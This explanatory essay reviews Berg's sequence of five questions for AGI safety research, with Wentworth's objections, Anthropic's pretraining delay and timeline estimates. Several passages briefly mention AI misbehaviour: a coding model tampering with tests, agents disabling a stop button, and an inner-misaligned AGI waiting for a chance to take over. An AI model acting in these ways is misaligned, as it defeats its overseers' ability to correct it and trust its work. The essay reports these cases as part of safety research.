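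The climate comparison has a serious weakness. Damage to the climate depends on total emissions, so everyone benefits even if only half the world's companies cut theirs. With AGI, a single developer that refuses to adopt the controls could cause a catastrophe, so persuading most developers might not be enough. This strengthens Berg's case for painless methods, and also makes laws harder to do without.

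Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides a recent test. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees also moved from improving capabilities to work such as alignment.

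In Berg's terms, this is a costly control that a company adopted without being legally required to. Amodei credits an incentive he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This resembles the pressure Berg wants, though it comes from job applicants rather than the public. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's attempt to stay in the lead also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

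How much the control slows development depends on the measure. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continues, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. For legislation, he suggested 60 to 90 days.

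The difference between those waiting periods fits Berg's trade-off well. Anthropic volunteered for a short wait and proposed a law that would impose the longer one on its competitors too. Holtman makes the stronger claim that companies typically adopt costly risk management only when a powerful state requires it. Anthropic's delay is a modest exception, but it doesn't establish that voluntary measures can go much further, especially at companies whose leaders worry less about the risk.

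### Counting breakthroughs

Berg's last question is how long researchers have to get the controls ready. The answer would matter less if AGI were likely to be harmless without them. In *Question 5*, Berg argues that anyone who believes this must claim that an AGI could pose no existential risk, whatever goal people gave it. They don't have to claim that much, because they can think a catastrophe unlikely without thinking it impossible. But Berg doesn't need such a strong argument, since even a modest chance of extinction is a good reason to have the controls ready before AGI arrives. Wentworth also thinks timelines barely matter, but for different reasons.

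Berg doesn't offer a date. He thinks people will make better estimates if they answer three smaller questions than if they guess the number of years directly:

- How many major breakthroughs does AGI still need?
- How long will the next one take?
- Will the gaps between breakthroughs shrink, grow or stay the same, on average?

Berg defines a breakthrough as a discovery that changes the field's basic approach. His examples are deep learning, Q-learning (an RL method that estimates the value of each action) and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He uses games to show that the gaps between breakthroughs could shrink, grow or stay the same. Solving a sudoku gets faster as the grid fills up, chess moves often get harder after the opening, and scoring in a sports match takes about as long at the end as at the start. He warns that people tend to assume a steady pace,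 as many did when COVID-19 cases were still few.

In Berg's worked example, Bob thinks that AGI needs two more breakthroughs, that the first is less than three years away, and that each wait will be shorter than the one before. There are three waits, counting the one between the second breakthrough and AGI, so the total is less than nine years. Berg puts Bob's average estimate at about six years, depending on how fast the waits shrink.

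Berg doesn't give a formula for this, but a simple one shows how much depends on the gaps. If the first gap is d years and each gap is r times as long as the one before, the total for two breakthroughs is d(1 + r + r²). With five breakthroughs there are six gaps, and the sum continues up to r⁵. For a first gap of three years, the totals are:

| Ratio of each gap to the last | Two breakthroughs | Five breakthroughs |
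|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.25 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 9 years | 18 years |
| 1.25 | 11.4 years | 33.8 years |

If each gap is half as long as the last, three extra breakthroughs add about eight months, and no number of breakthroughs could bring the total above six years. If each gap is a quarter longer than the last, the same three breakthroughs add more than 22 years. Berg is right that the estimate depends mostly on the answer to his question about the gaps.

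The question of timing is also the hardest to answer from history, as Berg's own examples show. Q-learning dates from 1989 and the transformer from 2017, but the trend depends on which date is used for deep learning. If it dates from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the gaps are 23 and then 5 years, and progress is speeding up. Using the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation instead gives gaps of 3 and then 28 years, which would mean progress is slowing down.

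According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This supports Bob's view that progress feeds on itself, although METR estimated the speed of improvement, not the number of breakthroughs.

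### Zeno's breakthrough

A commenter on *Question 5* came up with a case in which breakthroughs arrive faster and faster while progress slows down. The commenter called it "Zeno's breakthrough", after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about ever smaller steps. Each discovery takes less time than the one before but also adds less knowledge:

| Discovery | Time since the last | Knowledge gained | Gain per unit of time |
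|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The total gain never quite reaches 2, so AGI would never arrive if it needed 2 units of knowledge, even though someone who looked only at the dates would see acceleration. The commenter thought research often follows roughly this pattern, with more discoveries that each matter less.

Berg called it a very interesting counterexample. He said a gain of 1/8 or 1/16 is increasingly hard to call a breakthrough in his sense, but agreed that people should watch out for the problem.

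The commenter answered that the smaller gains do eventually stop looking like breakthroughs, but that the trend looks sound until then. Suppose any discovery worth at least 1/16 counts as a breakthrough. The first five qualify, and each takes less time than the last. The sixth is worth only 1/32, so it doesn't qualify. An observer then either concludes that progress has suddenly stalled, or lowers the threshold and draws another chart of accelerating breakthroughs. If each discovery were worth 99% of the last instead of half, the change would be more gradual and lowering the threshold would be more tempting.

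The commenter is right, and Berg's definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because Bob can use it to decide which discoveries to count but not how much each contributes. To say that AGI is two breakthroughs away, he must already have some idea of how much progress AGI requires and how much a typical breakthrough provides. If he estimates the rate of breakthroughs from small recent advances but assumes the remaining ones will be as large as the transformer, he will underestimate the time left. He can reduce the error by tracking what AI systems can do as well as how often researchers announce something new.

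### Playing against the clock

Even a rough timeline should affect how researchers work, and Berg explains this with chess. Playing with a clock changes how a player should look for a move, even though the rules stay the same. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering about 1.5 million sequences. Considering only the five most promising moves each time reduces that to 625. The psychologist Herbert Simon called this kind of search satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer when finding the best one would take too long.

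Berg thinks progress in AGI safety, like the quality of a player's move in a game, depends on how much time is available, how fast the search is, and how well the options to consider are chosen. The timeline sets the available time. More researchers could speed up the search, but he expects diminishing returns because millions of them would be very hard to coordinate. The remaining way to improve is to choose better questions to pursue, and he wrote the sequence to help with that. Ruling out two of the three architectures in the earlier example would cut the 60 combinations of architecture, outcome and control proposal to 20.

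In 2022 Berg didn't expect the search to speed up dramatically unless AI began to help with safety research. AI now speeds up AI development, as METR found at Anthropic, but that also shortens the time available if capabilities improve at least as fast as safety does. Choosing well what to examine would then matter even more. Ruling options out would also be riskier than in chess, where a player knows every legal move, because safety researchers who drop an architecture to save time may be dropping the one that developers end up building.

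## Objections, replies and later use

Berg's sequence had a modest reception. On 17 November 2025, nearly four years after publication, its nine posts had scores between 5 and 29 on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts. The introduction and the post deriving the field's goal had 57 of the total of 110 points, and no later post scored above 13. The sequence had 29 comments, including Berg's own. Fifteen were on the overview of the five questions, and eight of those were part of one argument between Berg and Wentworth.

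Votes are poor evidence of whether a framework is right. Wentworth's argument is more useful, because he rejected Berg's questions even though he had supplied Berg's starting point, that AGI safety is preparadigmatic.

### Are the five questions necessary?

Wentworth took the sequence's core claim to be that people must answer all five questions to minimize existential risk from AI. He replied that they don't have to answer any of them.

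Wentworth argues against the architecture question by comparison with thermodynamics, which sets limits that apply to every heat engine. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvins and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of that heat into work, whatever its design. He hopes for a theory of alignment that sets similar limits on every agent. He thinks this is possible because the alignment problem seems to be a general feature of strong optimization (very effective pursuit of a goal), so the details of any one architecture would be mostly noise. Work on one architecture may also become obsolete, since he estimates that a new one takes over about every five years. He therefore suspected that using Berg's first question to guide research could do harm.

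Berg agreed that researchers need to understand strong optimization in general, but saw no reason to assume that everything more specific was noise. He quoted his argument from *Question 2* that two AGIs can share a problem and still need different remedies. His example was instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. An AGI based on SL and one based on RL might both show this tendency, but the best way to prevent it might differ between them. He compared this to dog training, where some methods work on every breed, but Afghan hounds are apparently much harder to train than golden retrievers and may need something extra. Wentworth guessed that Afghan hounds just need more of the same training, but admitted he had read nothing on the subject.

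Holtman's stop-button design supports Berg here. Many kinds of agent might have a reason to disable a stop button, but Holtman's remedy works only if designers can choose the world model that the agent plans with. The thermodynamic comparison also has a weakness, since an engineer can't use a 40% limit on efficiency to work out how thick a boiler must be to avoid bursting. Wentworth might answer that the right theory of alignment would also cover the equivalent of boiler strength, but nobody has that theory yet.

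Wentworth's worry about obsolescence is harder to dismiss. Berg replied that by "architecture" he meant something far less specific than Wentworth imagined. A broad category such as "mostly SL" can still apply after a change of network design. But language models have moved from mostly SL toward much more RL since 2022, so even broad categories can become outdated within a few years. In a comment on another post, Berg agreed that the best alignment plans would survive such changes, and suggested that his sequence was an attempt at such a plan.

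### Failures nobody has listed

Wentworth thought the second and third questions could also do harm. Researchers who follow them would list the likely failures and find ways to prevent them, but he thinks the failures nobody lists are the ones that will kill people. On this point he recommended an essay on "security mindset" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wentworth would rather work out what people want and then find a strategy that systematically achieves it. Such a strategy would rule out many failures at once, including some that nobody had imagined.

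Berg found this interesting but asked how anyone could avoid unknown dangers, even in theory. He argued that a danger is no longer fully unknown if researchers can describe a strategy for dealing with it.

That reply doesn't work, because a proof can rule out bugs that nobody has imagined. If a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns its list in the right order, no bug can scramble the order. However, the proof covers only the requirements the programmer specified. If they forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. People notice such gaps by thinking about what could go wrong, so Wentworth's method still needs something like Berg's second question, though not a complete list of answers to it.

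### Implementation and timelines

Wentworth considered the fourth question the closest to being necessary, because somebody will have to implement something eventually. But he expected implementation to be relatively easy once researchers have any idea what to implement, so thinking about it in advance might not be very useful. Berg completely disagreed, saying that how hard it is would depend on how competitive the safe methods are and on the incentives of the people who control the AGI.

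Wentworth and Berg seem to mean different things by "implementation". Wentworth wrote about whether the core mathematics would be tractable and about the need for empirical feedback while developing a theory, which suggests he meant the engineering. Berg means getting companies and governments to adopt the result. Adoption could be hard even if the engineering were easy, as Anthropic's preference for a short voluntary wait and a longer compulsory one illustrates.

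Wentworth considers timelines roughly irrelevant to his own research, because he would take the shortest path to aligned AI however long it was. The usual objection is that if time is too short for a proper solution, researchers should try a hail Mary, a desperate plan with a small chance of working. He accepts this in principle but thinks a hail Mary almost never has the better odds.

His argument depends on how likely a proper solution is to work and how likely time is to be short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper solution has a 30% chance of working if there is enough time and no chance otherwise, while a hail Mary has a 5% chance and helps only if time is short. If there is a 50% chance that time is short, the proper solution has a 15% chance of success and the hail Mary 2.5%. The hail Mary is the better choice only if the chance that time is short exceeds about 86%. For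 someone who gives the proper solution only a 5% chance, that threshold drops to 50%. Wentworth acknowledged that people with less hope of a proper solution would disagree with him.

So Wentworth doesn't need a date for AGI, but he does need to believe it is probably not imminent, which is a rough answer to Berg's fifth question. Berg replied that many timelines lie between a desperate rush and unlimited time, and that the chances of success vary across them in ways that aren't obvious. Wentworth answered that the chances would have to vary enough to make the question unavoidable, and that Berg hadn't shown this.

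### From "necessary" to "probably necessary"

Wentworth repeatedly argued that the burden of proof is on Berg, who has to rule out every way around a question to show that it is necessary, whereas Wentworth needs only one possible way to show that it isn't. Wentworth is right, and Berg accepted the underlying definition, that a question is unnecessary if AGI could stop being a serious threat without anyone answering it.

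Wentworth also criticized Berg's method of finding the questions, which he suspected had started from a single approach to alignment. Wentworth recommended comparing a wide variety of approaches, looking for questions crucial to all of them, and then trying to invent an approach that avoids those questions. Berg called the criticism a bit uncharitable. He said he had talked to many safety researchers over the previous few months and every approach he had come across used his questions in some form, and he asked for a counterexample.

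Wentworth named most of the strategies associated with MIRI. Berg wanted a specific research agenda that ran from the present to safe AGI. Wentworth thought this was the wrong thing to ask for. He argued that nobody yet understands enough to write such an agenda with any hope of it working, and that anything claiming to be one is probably ignoring the hard parts. Berg asked which hard parts his sequence ignored, and Wentworth didn't name any.

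Berg then restated his claim more carefully, saying that the probability of success is approximately zero if researchers fail to think about one or more of the questions. He said he would drop the "probably" only in hindsight. This was partly a clarification, because his overview had already used "probably". More importantly, the restated claim only requires researchers to think about the questions, whereas the overview also required an agenda to answer them correctly. Wentworth had clearly thought about timelines before setting them aside, which is enough for the later version.

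Showing that a question is "probably necessary" also doesn't show that researchers who ignore it have an "approximately zero" chance of success. Suppose Berg is 80% confident that a question is necessary, and that if it isn't, researchers who ignore it have a 50% chance of success. Their overall chance is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. For that chance to be close to zero, Berg would have to be almost certain that the question is necessary, and would again carry most of the burden of proof.

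Berg's main defense was that the claim is "basically tautological", because anyone who wants to prevent AGI from doing bad things has to think ahead of its arrival about AGI, the bad things it might do and how to prevent them. This is hard to deny, but bridge builders likewise have to think about what kind of bridge they're building, how it might collapse, how to prevent that, how to make contractors follow the plans, and when it will open. Being tautological makes the questions harder to criticize but less informative about AGI, and it doesn't support Berg's more specific claims, such as the need to predict the learning architecture.

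Wentworth's case also gets weaker once Berg claims only that something is "probably necessary", not "necessary". The mere possibility of a general theory refutes the stronger claim, but to refute the weaker one, Wentworth would have to argue that researchers have a reasonable chance of finding the theory in time.

He did praise Berg for understanding that a paradigm needs necessary questions, because their necessity lets it apply to many different people's work. He thought most people who try to create paradigms get stuck because they don't understand this, and told Berg that he was probably past the biggest barrier. He said the next ones would involve a lot of frustrating work on frameworks that other people find flaws in.

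This praise is somewhat at odds with Berg's later replies, in which he said that necessity wasn't really his core claim and that he mainly wanted to offer a useful route from the field's current state to its goal. But in the sequence's conclusion, which he posted after this exchange, he returned to the strong version of the claim, that AGI safety research cannot succeed without answering the five questions, and called it the boldest claim of the sequence.

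### Patterns, concepts and good outcomes

A commenter called Charlie worried that the order of the questions, strictly from architecture to failure, could lead researchers to miss failures that many architectures share, which are a powerful clue to the nature of the problem. For example, the pneumonia classifier and the coding model that tampered with tests both exploited weak feedback, though they learned in different ways.

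Berg entirely agreed, and said that productive work can and should happen outside his sequence of steps. But in *Question 1* he still wants researchers to begin with specific architectures, because they will have to solve the problems specific to each architecture as well as the general ones. That is a good reason to study both kinds of problem, but it doesn't explain why the specific ones should come first.

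Another commenter, Tekhne, thought the questions divided the subject wrongly. Tekhne asked what an architecture is, why a good alignment strategy should look like "control", and why anyone needs a timeline to have an approach to alignment. Tekhne also objected that the phrase "minimizing bad outcomes" seemed to imply that safety is a matter of degree, which is controversial. Berg asked Tekhne to wait for the later posts, which do define his main terms. On the last point, he could have replied that the probability of extinction is a matter of degree even though extinction isn't. But if alignment works only when it is nearly perfect, a half-finished method may barely lower that probability.

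Robert, a more sympathetic reader, wanted the framework to explain how researchers should revise it as they learn. He also suggested aiming for good outcomes as well as avoiding bad ones. He pointed out that in many strategy games, players have to gain resources and avoid losses now while improving their ability to do both later. They often neglect that ability only when they are close to losing. Berg said he saw the sequence as a draft that would keep changing. He was less sure that the field needed to consider AGI's benefits in depth, but said he would agree if doing so turned out to be the best way to avoid existential risk.

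Robert's most useful suggestion was a sixth question, about how long it will take to develop stable safety measures. A forecast that AGI is ten years away is reassuring if they will take five years to develop, but alarming if they will take twenty. Berg's reply didn't address this suggestion.

Holtman defended the list after reading the whole sequence. He thought the questions could be starting points for many kinds of useful research. He attributed some of Wentworth's discomfort to an assumption, popular at MIRI and on LessWrong, that alignment first needs a scientific and philosophical revolution that makes all current paradigms obsolete, so specific questions about AGI are premature. Holtman considered that view just another paradigm. He preferred to combine existing paradigms from many disciplines, which he thought was more likely to produce usable methods, though he allowed that either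 school could produce something valuable.

This may explain why Wentworth prefers a general theory, but it doesn't address his point about the burden of proof, which would rest on Berg even if no revolution were needed. Wentworth also remarks that theory rarely gets far without empirical feedback, which puts his view closer to Holtman's than Holtman's description implies.

### A statement of priors

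In the conclusion of the sequence, Berg makes two practical proposals that don't depend on whether the questions are strictly necessary. One is that researchers begin each technical paper with a short statement of the prior beliefs they bring to the work. He gives a sample from an imaginary researcher, whose views are not his own. The researcher answers the five questions and adds that they used to be more agnostic about architecture but are now far more confident that AGI will use SL.

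Google DeepMind published a much longer document of a similar kind in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues set out their assumptions about how AGI will develop before they describe how to make it safe. Their approach fits Berg's headings fairly well:

| Question | Berg's imaginary researcher | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Human-level, mostly SL with some RL, a little learning after deployment | Current methods continue, and AI can exceed human ability |
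| Bad outcomes | Inner misalignment, instrumental convergence | Mainly misuse and misalignment |
| Controls | Training an AI to imitate a person who has AI help; human-like social cognition | Better oversight and training, plus monitoring and access limits in case they fail |
| Getting them used | Make adoption as easy as possible, with few added incentives | Favor methods that fit into current AI development |
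| Timeline | About 20 years, with three breakthroughs at a steady pace | Uncertain, possibly by 2030, and progress may accelerate |

The match isn't evidence that Berg influenced DeepMind, since anyone planning for a technology that doesn't exist yet has to make assumptions like these. DeepMind's document also contains an assumption that Berg's template doesn't include. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If they are right, developers could test safety methods on weaker systems before needing them for stronger ones.

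Berg's format is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. If Wentworth had filled it in, he might have written "any" for architecture and "irrelevant" for the timeline, and readers would have seen immediately where he and Berg differed. But the format's short entries don't explain why someone holds a view, whereas DeepMind argues for its assumptions at length, so readers can judge them.

### Polling the field

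The other proposal is to poll safety researchers regularly on the same questions. Berg imagines learning from such a poll that only 15% of them work on AGIs that learn after deployment, or that far fewer work on getting controls adopted than on inventing them. Researchers could use these figures to identify neglected areas, but would still have to judge whether those areas deserve more people.

Berg later helped run two surveys of this community at AE Studio, a company where he does alignment research. One was for alignment researchers and the other for effective altruists, and the results appeared in 2024 as *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. A reader asked how the team had dealt with the overlap between the two groups. Berg replied that it had recruited them through separate channels and asked everyone how involved they were in alignment. The answers differed significantly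 between the surveys, and the main results held up when the team changed its exclusion rules.

Berg took the difference as strong evidence that the samples were completely separate. It is good evidence that the groups differ on average, but some people may still have answered both surveys. A regular poll like the one he proposed in 2022 would have a similar problem, since results might change from year to year because different people responded, as well as because researchers' beliefs changed.

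Another reader expected more committed effective altruists to give AI risk a higher priority. Berg tested this by comparing people who had spent less than one year in the movement with those who had spent longer, then repeated the comparison at two years. He found no threshold at which the two groups differed significantly in how promising they considered the cause, though he warned that years of experience may be a poor measure of commitment.

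### Brains, paradigms and painless safety

Berg's later work continues several of the sequence's themes, including the idea that safety researchers can learn from algorithms in the brain. In comments on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), Berg argued that people rely on human supervisors without knowing why they trust some humans, and that researchers should find out why. A reader suggested that trust depends on a person's social history, which would be hard to reproduce in a machine. Berg replied that young children, and even chimpanzees, instinctively help others who seem to be struggling. He hoped to identify the algorithms behind this and use them in reinforcement learning.

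Human social instincts would give an AGI some of the internal control that Berg thought researchers had neglected. But he also says in the sequence that no person would reliably pass the test of controlling a superintelligence. An AGI with these instincts might therefore be only about as trustworthy as a person, which he doesn't consider enough.

Berg also kept trying to predict the architecture of AGI. Later in 2022, a group of 27 researchers, including Meta's chief AI scientist and staff at DeepMind, called for more AI research based on neuroscience. Berg thought this made brain-like AGI more probable, because such people could direct large laboratories toward it. A critic pointed out that the share of language researchers who believed that scaling up existing methods could solve everything had risen from 5% in 2018 to 17% in 2022. Berg replied that a straight line through those figures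 would reach 56% by 2035, and doubted that anyone should extrapolate that way. He was right that the statistic was weak evidence, but the leading systems since then have been language models, so the laboratories' stated intentions were not a reliable guide either.

In other comments, Berg returned to Kuhn's point that people who know an existing paradigm well find it hard to judge a new one. A reader cited research suggesting that some scientific revolutions happened too quickly for one generation of scientists to have replaced another. Berg answered that a study of successful revolutions leaves out the ideas that opponents suppressed, and that a new theory can go without funding even if individual scientists accept it. Such resistance doesn't explain Wentworth's objections, though, because Wentworth also wants a new paradigm.

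Berg has also taken his argument for painless safety methods further by looking for methods with a negative "alignment tax". The tax is what developers give up in performance or money to make an AI safer, so developers would want to use a method with a negative tax anyway because it makes the AI better. In his climate example, the equivalent would be a smokestack device that also saves fuel. His early example is training on human feedback, which makes models both more useful and less willing to explain how to produce anthrax. He agrees with critics that this training hasn't solved alignment.

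A negative tax removes much of the need to persuade companies to adopt a method, but it gives them a reason to adopt it only as far as it improves the product. Inner misalignment is a hard case because an AGI that is waiting for a chance to take over can be an excellent product until then.
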